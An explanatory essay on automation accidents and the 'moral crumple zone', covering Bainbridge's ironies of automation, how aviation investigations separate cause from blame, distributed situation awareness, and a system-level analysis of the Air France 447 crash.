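# System-level analysis of automation accidents and the moral crumple zone

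## Automation, operators and the difference between cause and blame

Automation is a device or program that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft at its altitude, and a controller in a chemical plant keeps a reactor at its set temperature. Most such systems still have an operator, a person who runs or supervises them, such as a pilot, a control-room worker or a safety driver in a test car. Normally the automation does the routine work and the operator mostly watches. The operator matters most in the rare cases that the automation cannot handle, such as when a sensor fails or conditions move outside the range its designers planned for. Control then passes back to the operator in what is called the handover, which tends to come with little warning and when something is already wrong.

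When an automated system is involved in an accident, the operator is usually the person closest to it and the last who might have prevented it. It is harder to say whether the failure was therefore the operator's. That depends partly on how supervising automation affects the people who do it, and the standard account of those effects is more than forty years old.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

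Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automates as much as possible. But designers also make errors, which later cause operating problems. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody may have thought much about. These tasks consist of watching the automation and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced to do so.

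Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies showing that experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting quickly and smoothly with few adjustments, while under inexperienced operators the process swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades when automation leaves it unused, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again at the handover. Such an operator has to make a change and wait to see its effect, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. A handover also usually means that the process is misbehaving and needs unusual actions, which require more skill than average when the operator's own skill has declined.

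Diagnosing the fault also requires knowledge. People can recall what they know about a plant efficiently only if they use that knowledge often. They acquire it through practice and feedback, and retain little from classroom teaching alone. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An operator also needs to know what the process is doing and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for this. In a sudden handover, the operator has no time to do so and must make decisions with very little information.

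Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automatic system was close to hopeless. Citing vigilance studies published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. Computers are used because they can weigh more variables, faster, than a person can, so a person who has to check their decisions in real time has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

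The resulting job is dull but carries great responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to build or keep the abilities it demands. At one automated plant she knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

She described the limits of her remedies. Operators can run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator, but they cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in a pressurised water reactor, she held that a reliable automatic response is necessary, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

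Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of its own, and some of the evidence it reviews is more favourable to automation. In one comparison, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. Bainbridge's argument concerns a kind of job and its likely effects, and it gives good reason to expect poor handovers from capable people. It cannot show that the operator in any particular accident had lost the relevant skill, or that more practice would have prevented the accident.

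### Four questions about one accident

Suppose a controller doses a town's swimming pool with chlorine, adding more when a sensor's reading falls, while one attendant watches the panel. The sensor drifts and begins to read too low, so the controller keeps adding chlorine. An alarm sounds because the dosing pump has run unusually long. The same alarm has sounded falsely thirty times that week, and the attendant silences it without testing the water. Twelve swimmers go to hospital. The pool's manager had put off the sensor's calibration by two months to save money.

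The causes of the accident were the drifting sensor, a controller with no second sensor to check the first, the postponed calibration, the run of false alarms and the silenced alarm. If almost any one of these had been absent, the swimmers would probably have gone home well. Some of these causes were not the result of anyone's actions, since sensors drift.

Who made an error is a narrower question, because an error is an act or omission that falls short of some standard. If the written procedure requires a water test after every alarm, the attendant fell short of it. But if no one working alone could do thirty extra tests a week, the procedure looks like somebody's error, and so does the manager's decision about the calibration. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about who made an error because they apply different standards.

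Blame is moral criticism, and whether the attendant deserves it depends on what he or she could have known and done at the time. Few people would judge an attendant on the first day of work, whom nobody had shown the test kit, as harshly as one who silenced the alarm to keep watching football, even though both made the same error and the swimmers were equally hurt.

Liability is the legal question of who must pay compensation or face punishment. In many legal systems, an employer must pay for harm its staff negligently cause at work, so the town could owe damages even though no councillor did anything wrong. The manager may deserve much of the blame but might never appear in court.

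Ordinary language mixes up questions of cause and blame. When a headline gives "human error" as the cause of a crash, many readers will take it as a verdict on a person, though the finding is about causes and errors.

### Why safety investigations leave blame aside

International aviation rules deliberately separate finding the cause of an accident from assigning blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for official air accident investigations in an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. *Annex 13* (2024), now in its thirteenth edition, makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of a safety investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability.

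Official definitions also separate cause from blame. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident; identifying them does not imply fault or liability. A contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) uses the same definition of causes and requires safety investigations to be independent of any proceedings over blame. Under such rules, an investigator at the swimming pool would list both the silenced alarm and the drifting sensor, and recommend a second sensor and perhaps a better alarm, without judging the attendant's character.

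This restraint is mainly meant to encourage candour. The people who were at the controls often know things that no recorder captured. ICAO reasons that if investigators' notes of what they said are later used in a disciplinary hearing or a trial, they and their colleagues will say less next time. Legal compulsion is only partly effective, because witnesses still control how much they tell and how well. The annex therefore protects certain records. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) lists them, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, private medical information, the investigators' own analysis and opinions, and the draft of the final report. A state may release these records for other purposes only if a designated authority, which can be a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and later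 investigations. ICAO's manual acknowledges that victims' families and the public also have a claim to openness and accountability.

Another reason is that investigators and courts use different methods. Investigators look for as many contributing factors as they can, because each is a possible point of prevention, and they may rely on hypotheses to find them. A court has to decide whether a particular person or company breached a legal duty, using evidence that the other side can challenge. A list of factors that is useful for prevention can therefore mislead a court.

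States have not fully put the rules into practice. ICAO audits whether they have arrangements that keep the safety investigation separate from the judicial one and let the two cooperate. Desjardin put worldwide implementation of these arrangements at about 42 per cent in October 2020.

### How the findings reach the press and the courts

Findings must be public to help prevent accidents, because airlines and manufacturers elsewhere can act only on findings they can read. According to ICAO's fact sheet *Accident Investigation*, the state in charge of the investigation must publish its final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. The protection that covers the draft does not apply to the final report, and investigators cannot control how newspapers summarize it after publication.

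The argument about blame often starts long before then. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad, and 260 people died. On the first anniversary, India's investigators rejected speculative media accounts and said they had never meant their preliminary report to assign blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). The country's pilots' federation complained that the inquiry focused unfairly on pilot error, as Outlook India's *Why Indian Pilots are Challenging the AI-171 Investigation* reports. The father of one of the dead pilots was among those who asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation under its supervision. The government told the court that the final report was nearly complete and asked for two to three more weeks, as Mehta reported in *Air India AI 171 Crash*. In late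 July 2026 it promised to give the judges the draft in a sealed cover in early October, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). More than a year after the crash, people were still disputing the pilots' part in it without an official finding on its causes.

Some national courts have also reportedly used final reports to establish responsibility, according to ICAO workshop slides, which give an English case as the example. A vintage aircraft crashed in Dorset, killing a passenger, Orlando Rogers. *The Ghost of the Rule in Hollington v Hewthorn* (2014) recounts that his dependants sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle, for negligence and wanted to use the official report as evidence because its findings on the cause helped their case. Hoyle objected, but Leggatt (2013), in *Rogers v Hoyle*, held that a civil court could admit such a report, and the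 Court of Appeal agreed. HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014) contrasts this ruling with the rule that these reports exist only to prevent accidents. A judge does not have to adopt the conclusions of an admitted report, but can treat its findings about cause as evidence about liability.

In the United States, federal law forbids any use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a civil action for damages. Federal regulations specify that this bar covers the report in which the Board determines the probable cause. Litigants may use the investigators' separate factual report. A claimant can therefore show a jury what the investigators found, but has to prove by other means why the aircraft crashed.

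### Two claims about operators and automation

Much of the research on these accidents supports or disputes one of two claims. The first, about causes, is that the error often lies in coordination, meaning how people, devices and organisations shared information and divided the work, and less often in one person's thinking. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts explanations based on the individual mind with those based on distributed cognition, an approach that studies remembering, calculating and deciding as the joint work of people and their tools.

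The other claim is that blame falls on the nearest operator anyway. Elish (2019) calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure over which they had only limited control.

Either claim could be true without the other. At the swimming pool, the town's arrangements may have been as bad as Bainbridge would fear, and the attendant may still have been watching football. The local paper might then be partly right to blame the attendant. One has to reconstruct the accident to learn whether coordination failed, and look at what newspapers, juries and the public did afterwards to learn where blame went. Judging whether the attendant deserved the blame requires a moral standard as well as the facts.

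## Error as a failure of coordination

An analyst looking for an error in coordination has to study something larger than one person. The unit of analysis, or the thing researchers set out to explain, is here a sociotechnical system, which consists of the people, devices, procedures and organisations that produce an outcome together. When a pilot forgets a speed, a psychologist who takes the pilot as the unit looks at attention, memory and training. An analyst who takes the system as the unit asks how the right speed normally gets from the aircraft's instruments to the pilot moving the flap lever, and where that process failed this time.

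The system's boundary depends on the question being studied. *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations* (Harris, 2013) compares the possible boundaries around an airliner to the skins of an onion. A study of a misread dial might cover only the cockpit, but a study of why the airline bought that dial would have to look beyond it.

### How a cockpit remembers

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Edwin Hutchins (1995) applied distributed cognition to one routine task in landing a jet. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. A wing shaped for fast flight cannot produce enough lift at low speed, so as the jet slows to land, the crew extends movable surfaces on the wing, called slats and flaps, in stages. Below a certain speed the wing stalls, meaning it abruptly loses lift, so each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends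 on the aircraft's weight.

On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the pilot who is not flying prepares these speeds about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do. This pilot reads the weight from a panel that computes it continuously, finds the card for that weight in a printed booklet and puts it where both pilots can see it. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives a minimum of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps fully extended. The pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots mark them by sliding small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their own airspeed dials. Later, as the needle nears a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting and the other pilot moves the lever. Neither has to recall a number, because both can see where the needle is relative to the bugs.

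Hutchins concluded that the speed bugs are part of how "the cockpit system remembers speeds" and do not improve the pilots' own memory. By memory he meant that the crew creates a record inside the cockpit, saves it and later uses it to organise their actions. The same speeds are on the card, on two dials, in the pilots' spoken words and probably in their heads, so the crew can catch a mistake in one place by comparing it with the others.

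The approach is practical because a researcher can watch a card and a dial directly, but can only infer what is in a pilot's head. Researchers can also find methods that nobody designed. Pilots judge whether they are within five knots of the landing speed by using the base of another pointer as a ruler, because it happens to be about ten knots wide. An engineer who made that pointer narrower could spoil the method without knowing it existed.

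Hutchins based his somewhat stylised account on an airline's manual, and he had never seen a crew fail to work out and set the speeds. His paper explains how coordination succeeds, so other researchers had to adapt the approach to explain accidents.

### Distributed situation awareness

They did so with the idea of situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on around you. The most widely used model, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels, all of which take place in a person's head: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next.

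Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, applied the idea to whole systems. In their example, a fire-fighter carries a gas analyser into a building. The analyser measures the toxic gas and shows that it is above a threshold, so the fire-fighter decides to leave. The incident commander does not see the reading and does not need to, because seeing the fire-fighter pause in the doorway is enough to work out that the crew is at risk. The commander then orders everyone back to the vehicles.

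Distributed situation awareness is the information in use across a whole system during a task, whichever person or device holds it. Stanton and colleagues studied it in a simulator of a Royal Navy frigate's operations room and mapped the information the team drew on at each stage of an air attack. Some of what passes between people in such a team is unspoken, such as a pause in a doorway, and a commander watching a data feed in another town might miss it. This may be one reason distance makes coordination harder. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) attributes the difficulty to remote teams' reliance on communicating through technology and working at different times.

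### Four ways a transaction can fail

*Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (Salmon, Walker and Stanton, 2016) explains accidents by looking at transactions. A transaction is an exchange of information between two people or devices that changes what the receiver can do. The receiver may use the information differently from the sender. For example, the flying pilot uses the airspeed to control the aircraft, while the other pilot uses it to check the flying.

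Salmon and colleagues identified four kinds of failure from their analysis of the Air France 447 crash and earlier accident studies. The cockpit examples here are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | The exchange does not take place. | A fuel pump stops, and no light or message in the cockpit shows it. |
| Inappropriate | The exchange takes place, but its content is wrong. | The first officer reads out the landing speed for the wrong weight. |
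| Incomplete | Only part of the information gets across. | The outgoing crew mentions a faulty hydraulic pump but not which one. |
| Misunderstood | The receiver misinterprets the information. | A pilot takes the altitude warning for a call from the cabin. |

An absent transaction is not always someone's mistake, because the category includes exchanges that would have helped but that no procedure or display provided for. A transaction can also fail between two devices before any person is involved, as when a sensor sends a false reading to an autopilot. Salmon and colleagues believe that such failures underlie accidents in complex sociotechnical systems, but say the four categories still need testing.

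### The argument step by step

The case for saying that the system failed runs as follows, where an agent is any person or device that holds information or passes it on:

1. The task needs information that is spread over several agents.
2. No single agent has all of this information, or needs to have it.
3. The failure consisted in information not reaching the agent that needed it.
4. Therefore the system failed, and not one of its members.

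Information in an airliner is clearly spread across several sources. The MD-80's crew, for example, gets the weight from a computer and the speeds from a card. A glider pilot who lands in a field by eye uses far fewer sources, but even that pilot had an instructor and a weather forecast. An analyst can show that information is spread out in almost any task by drawing the boundary widely enough, so showing this proves little on its own.

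There is more room for dispute about what each agent needs to know. Stanton and colleagues argue that team members should not always share the same awareness, because they have different purposes. Harris agrees for most of a flight, when one pilot handles the flying and navigation and the other handles the radio, the weather and the checklists. It would be inefficient for both to keep track of everything. But when the crew follows radio beams down to a runway, Harris thinks the two pilots' understanding of the situation should overlap completely. The monitoring pilot can hardly catch a mistake without knowing the correct action. Even then, neither pilot needs the speeds for every other weight in the booklet, so the premise still holds, but there are some facts that both pilots must know.

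Investigators have to establish for each accident whether information failed to arrive. Suppose the first officer calls out "ten knots slow" and the captain hears this, understands it and raises the nose anyway, which slows the aircraft further until it stalls. The captain received the information but misused it. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, distinguishes awareness from decision, choice and action. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, cite an earlier team's observation that a pilot can have good awareness and still fly badly because of poor motor skills, coordination or attitude. A pilot can also perform well with little awareness when the automation is flying.

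No accident could ever be evidence against the theory if every misuse of information, including the captain's, counted as a misunderstood transaction. Even a real misunderstanding fits the third premise awkwardly, because the message arrived and the receiver misinterpreted it. The alarm may have been so poorly designed that most pilots would misread it, or it may have been clear and this pilot poorly prepared. Investigators can get some idea of which is true by looking at how other crews responded to the same alarm.

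Even if all three premises hold, they show that coordination failed but don't rule out individual fault. An incomplete briefing, for example, is a failure between two people and may also be a lapse by the one who gave it. To clear every member, an analyst would also have to show that each did what could reasonably be expected with the time and information they had.

### Endsley's reply: only people are aware

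Endsley argues that awareness cannot be spread over people and devices because only people are aware of anything. In her view, a display holds data until somebody takes them in. She also argues that if awareness belonged to the system, it would be enough for the system to contain the necessary information, even if the person who had to act never saw it. Wickens agrees with her about the fallacies in rival accounts.

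Her point about information being "somewhere" does not count against Salmon and colleagues' version of the theory. They require the right information to reach the right agent at the right time, so a warning on a screen that nobody can see also counts as a failure on their account.

Endsley's point about devices is stronger. A gas analyser left in an empty building would keep displaying a reading without understanding that gas is dangerous. Stanton and colleagues partly concede this when they explain that a device counts as aware because it holds information relevant to the situation. Endsley has no reason to deny that the analyser is aware in that sense, and much of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "aware".

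The two accounts can also be used together. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) concerns tasks that people and AI systems hand to each other. It uses Endsley's levels to work out what a handover report should contain, for example that a door is locked, that this blocks progress towards the current goal, and that the receiver will soon need a key. It then uses the distributed account because team members have access to different information. The paper cites a review that found nineteen handover techniques used in healthcare, aviation, energy and other high-risk industries.

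### Dekker's objection: hindsight

Dekker objects to treating "loss of situation awareness" as a cause of accidents. After a crash, investigators know which facts mattered, so they will always find a gap between what they know and what the crew knew at the time. For Dekker, the phrase describes only that gap.

Suppose investigators conclude that a crew flew into a hill because they had lost awareness of the terrain. If the only evidence for the loss is that they hit the hill, the explanation is circular. Flach (1995) gave this warning in *Situation Awareness*, twenty years before Dekker. He thought the term "situation awareness" was useful for describing what happens between people and their surroundings, but called it a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when used as a cause. Dekker also worries about its use in court. If operators have a duty to stay aware, a loss of awareness starts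 to look like negligence, and he reports that prosecutors have argued this.

Salmon and colleagues share Dekker's concern about blaming individuals, and say instead that the system lost awareness. But if the crash is the only evidence, saying that the system lost awareness of the hill is as circular as saying that the crew did. Their method also involves some hindsight. They identified the information missing on Air France 447 from what the official report suggested the crew or the cockpit systems should have had. When a third analyst coded the report independently, agreement with the first two was 91 per cent on the information that was present but only 75 per cent on what was missing.

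Evidence about particular transactions can avoid the circularity if it does not depend on the outcome. A recording may show when the terrain warning sounded, or an engineer may find that the display was switched off, and these facts would still be true if the aircraft had cleared the hill. Hindsight still affects which absent transactions an analyst mentions, because countless messages were never sent and only a few would have prevented the crash. Selecting those few is reasonable when the aim is to design a better cockpit, but it does not show that anyone should have seen the need for them beforehand.

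### How much accident analysis needs to claim

Researchers make two claims about systems. The modest claim is that the system is the better unit for explaining an accident, because the explanation depends on how information moved between people and devices. The strong claim is that the system itself knows things or makes errors. Salmon and colleagues make the strong claim when they write that systems lose situation awareness, "not the individuals working within them", and that one person's loss of awareness cannot be the cause of an accident. Hutchins's definition of a cockpit's memory requires only that the crew save records and use them later, although his wording may suggest the strong claim. He also says that knowing about the people remains important.

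Accident analysts can study a cockpit as a system without assuming that the cockpit itself remembers anything. Suppose an MD-80's first officer picks the speed card for 112,000 pounds when the aircraft weighs 122,000, and both pilots set their speed bugs too low. An investigator can trace the wrong speeds from the card to the dials and find that neither pilot compared the card with the weight panel a few inches above it. The investigator might then recommend adding that comparison to the checklist or having a computer select the speeds. Someone who believed the cockpit itself had misremembered would make the same recommendations. Analysts who treat accidents as failures of control also study whole systems without calling them aware.

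The strong claim can also hinder an investigation, because an investigator who has ruled out individual error in advance may not ask why the first officer picked the wrong card. The first officer may have been tired or badly trained, or the print may have been hard to read, and each of these calls for a different remedy. In their review, Stanton, Salmon and Walker instead recommend choosing a model of individuals, teams or systems to suit the problem. If the pilot received clear information in time and still did the wrong thing, the investigator needs to study the pilot.

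## The loss of Air France 447 analysed as a system

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Salmon and colleagues chose this accident to argue that systems lose situation awareness, not the individuals in them. The accident partly supports their argument. It began when sensors sent false readings to computers, and the displays then left out much of what the pilots needed. But the icing that caused the false readings lasted only about a minute, and one pilot's inputs put an otherwise working aircraft into a stall that lasted until it hit the sea.

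The main record of the flight is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. The BEA worked largely from the flight recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed almost two years after the crash. The report gives all times in Coordinated Universal Time.

### Before the autopilot disconnected

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, took off at 22:29 on 31 May. It carried three pilots because the planned duty of 12 hours 45 minutes exceeded the airline's ten-hour limit for a standard crew. The captain was 58 and had almost 11,000 flying hours. The copilot who later sat in the left seat had 6,547 hours, 4,479 of them on the A330. The copilot in the right seat had 2,936 hours, 807 of them on the A330.

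By two in the morning the crew were approaching the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator. The right-seat copilot, who was flying, had suggested several times that they climb above the cloud, but the captain gave no clear answer. At about 2:02 the captain left the cockpit to rest, as captains at Air France commonly did at that point in the flight. He had implicitly made the right-seat copilot, the less experienced of the two, his deputy, but he did not say so in front of both men or leave instructions for crossing the storms. The left-seat copilot became the monitoring pilot, whose job is to watch the flying and deal with faults. At about 2:08 the copilots turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar.

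They were now flying through ice crystals, which can block a Pitot probe, a small tube that faces the oncoming air and measures its pressure. Computers compare that pressure with the pressure of the surrounding air to work out the aircraft's speed. The A330 has three heated probes. If ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them, they pile up inside. The measured pressure then falls, and so does the indicated speed. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

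### From the handover to the sea

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds had become inconsistent. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the automatic thrust control soon disconnected too.

The false speeds also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. Each pilot of an A330 has a sidestick, a small lever that sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules known as control laws. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle to stay up, which is why low speed is dangerous. Normal law keeps the angle below the stalling point even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the speeds became unreliable, the computers switched to alternate law, which lacks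 this protection and has only a stall warning, a voice repeating "stall" followed by a sound like a cricket. The aircraft also responded differently to sideways movements of the stick.

A gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The flying pilot moved the stick left and back, then swung it from side to side almost as far as it would go, while the nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time. At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds and then mentioned alternate law. He read out fault messages, noticed that they were climbing and asked the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The left-hand speed display became correct again at about 2:10:36, after 29 seconds of wrong readings. It showed 223 knots, and the aircraft had lost about 50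 knots in the climb.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again, and this time it lasted 54 seconds. The flying pilot selected full thrust and raised the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above its cruising altitude, and then began falling. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took the controls, and the flying pilot took them back almost at once without saying so.

When the captain returned five seconds later, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and losing 10,000 feet a minute. Its angle of attack was more than 40 degrees. The flying pilot then held the stick back and fully to the left for about half a minute. Shortly before 2:14 both copilots moved their sidesticks at the same time, and the flying pilot told the other to take the controls. The recording ended at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, with the nose still 16 degrees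 above the horizon.

The BEA simulated the aircraft's behaviour up to 2:10:54 to find out how much of this was due to the weather. The turbulence was light, and the climb came mainly from the flying pilot's inputs. If he had not touched the stick, the aircraft would gradually have rolled to one side, but its altitude would have changed little.

### What the pilots could see and hear

The autopilot's alarm first alerted the crew to the problem, and nothing as noticeable drew their attention to the speed. The blocked probes also made the altitude reading wrong, because the computers use the aircraft's speed to correct it. The flying pilot's display showed a loss of about 330 feet and a descent of about 600 feet a minute. The BEA thought that he may at first have pulled back to return to cruising altitude, and that surprise made the movement too large.

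That would explain a brief pull better than a long one. The investigators found it much harder to explain why he continued. They checked whether he was pulling back by accident while correcting the roll, but his seat was suitably adjusted, and in the control check before take-off his sideways inputs had not caused any pitch input. The explanations they left open included that the roll took up all his attention, or that under stress he was carrying out the climb he had wanted for the past half hour.

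On the A330, a central screen lists faults and often gives the steps for dealing with them. None of its messages that night identified the airspeed fault, although the flight-control computers had in a sense detected it. They had switched to alternate law because of a check designed for events such as the icing of several probes. The result of that check would have been very useful to the crew, but no display showed it plainly. The screen showed a maximum speed to respect but no minimum. The BEA noted that this could make a crew fear flying too fast, and a pilot who fears this may instinctively raise the nose.

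Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed required the pilot to turn off the automatic systems and set a nose angle and thrust known to keep the aircraft level. Neither copilot called for it. Both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but the screen had shown no fault messages during that exercise, and a series of them appeared on the night of the accident.

The flight director may also have encouraged the flying pilot to keep the nose up. It is a pair of crossbars on the display that show which way to steer to follow the autopilot's targets. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and nobody switched them off, although the procedure required it. For most of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning, their target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute.

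The monitoring pilot could not easily see what his colleague was doing. The two sidesticks have no mechanical link, so one stays still when the other moves. It was night, they were in cloud, and the flying pilot never said what he was trying to achieve. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb on his instruments when it was already well under way.

The angle of attack at which the stall warning sounds depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. When all three pitot probes were iced, the computers used a speed that was far too low, which raised the threshold and probably silenced the first warnings early. The BEA calculated that the warning should have continued for about two more seconds and then sounded again for another two. The monitoring pilot asked "What is that?", possibly about the warning.

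The other weakness, in the stall warning, appeared once the aircraft had stalled. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. Designers included this rule to prevent false alarms, since the sensors need enough airflow to work. But this stall was so severe that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped as the captain entered the cockpit. About half a minute later, the flying pilot correctly pushed the stick forward. The angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

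The recorders can't show whether the alarm taught him to keep pulling. The pattern was also less regular than that explanation implies, since the investigators linked two of the warning's ten returns to movements that raised the nose. Nor can the rule explain the first 54 seconds, when the warning sounded correctly and continuously. Six seconds into that period, the airframe was probably shaking hard enough for a test pilot to consider it a deterrent.

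The BEA gave several possible reasons why neither copilot responded to the stall warning. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the preceding 46 seconds. People who are busy with a visual task may miss a rare sound, especially if it conflicts with what they see. The pilots also had no display of the angle of attack. A marker on the speed scale normally shows where the stall warning will begin, but it disappears when the computers reject the speed readings.

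### The accident as a set of failed transactions

Salmon and colleagues divided the accident into three phases, separated by the autopilot's disconnection and the captain's return. They used sixteen pages of the BEA's analysis and a translation of the cockpit recording to draw a network of the information in use in each phase. Each point in a network is a concept, such as "turbulence" or "flight level", and each line is a relationship in the text. For example, the BEA wrote that the flying pilot mentioned the storm belt, turbulence and the choice of altitude when he briefed his colleague, so the analysts linked "briefing" to those three concepts. They listed the missing concepts separately.

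In the first phase, the missing concepts included the flying pilot's worry about the storms, a decision on his request to climb, the copilots' roles and the freezing of the probes. The second phase lasted only 97 seconds, but its network is larger and has more gaps, including the flying pilot's inputs and intentions, the change of control law, the correct procedure and the stall. After the captain returned, the three pilots still had no diagnosis, and the captain did not know what the flying pilot had been doing with his stick.

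The analysts then matched some of these gaps to failed transactions. The table gives seven of their fifteen examples.

| Phase | What did not get across | Between | Type of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before disconnection | The flying pilot's worry about the storms | Flying pilot and captain | Absent |
| Before disconnection | The correct airspeed | Probes and cockpit systems | Inappropriate |
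| Before disconnection | That the probes had frozen | Probes, displays and copilots | Absent |
| Until the captain's return | Why the autopilot had disconnected | Fault screen and copilots | Absent |
| Until the captain's return | The flying pilot's inputs | Sidesticks and copilots | Absent |
| Until the captain's return | The stall warning | Warning system and copilots | Misunderstood |
| After the captain's return | The sequence of events so far | Copilots and captain | Incomplete |

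The analysis is most convincing where it leads to a specific remedy. If the monitoring pilot could not tell that his colleague was pulling back, retraining the flying pilot would solve only part of the problem. Salmon and colleagues suggest that pilots should say what they are doing and that the cockpit should also show it, for example through feedback in the sidesticks, so that if one fails, the other may still work. Their list leaves out the false indication of altitude loss and the crossbars' signal to climb, both of which would support their case.

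Some of the gaps mattered less than the list implies. The analysts note that a data link to air traffic control in Dakar had failed to connect, and that otherwise the loss of altitude would have produced an alert on a controller's screen. The BEA tested this with the system's designer and found that a connected system would have received a message about the change of altitude at 2:10. The controller could then have tried to contact the crew. But the warning that the aircraft had left its assigned altitude would not have come until 2:17, more than two minutes after the crash. A working link might have helped the search begin sooner, but it is unlikely to have saved the flight.

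The change to alternate law is also hard to classify as a missing concept. Salmon and colleagues suggest that the flying pilot, if unaware of it, could have thought the aircraft was impossible to stall. But the monitoring pilot said "alternate law" eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, so the information was available in the cockpit for most of the second phase. Nobody can establish whether the flying pilot took it in. A single network for the whole phase cannot show that something was unknown at first and spoken aloud seconds later.

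Seven of the fifteen failed transactions were between pilots alone. For example, the captain left without giving instructions, and the flying pilot did not say what he intended. Of the other eight, only one was entirely between devices. The evidence supports the paper's claim that awareness was not lost by "the aircrew alone", but not its stronger claim that individuals do not lose awareness at all.

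The stall warning is the most difficult case for a system-level analysis. Calling it a misunderstood transaction doesn't explain why it had no effect. If other alarms drowned it out, engineers should reduce the competing alarms, but if the copilots heard it and did not believe it, they needed to learn when to trust it.

Salmon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody involved in the flight or the investigation checked their networks, and they describe the networks as snapshots that are probably incomplete. They did not measure how far the analysts agreed on the relationships between concepts. They attribute the analysts' lower agreement on missing concepts to a lack of practice in coding what is absent, and suggest defining a missing concept more clearly.

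### How protection can reduce experience

A list of failed transactions covers a few minutes in one cockpit and does little to explain why two qualified pilots were so unprepared for an aircraft that needed only small corrections to stay level. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, looked for an explanation in the preceding years of safe flying.

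One analysis of the accident starts from the idea that an organisation fails when it attempts something beyond its capabilities, which other researchers had developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Some limits are internal, such as the skills of its staff, and others are external, such as regulations or the laws of physics. Cockpit automation affects both kinds. It lets a crew do more by taking over routine work, but it also restricts what they can do. An A330 under normal law prevents its pilots from stalling it, so they can spend a whole career on the aircraft without coming near a stall. If the protection suddenly disappears, they are in conditions it had always kept them out of, and they have very little time to work out what the aircraft is doing.

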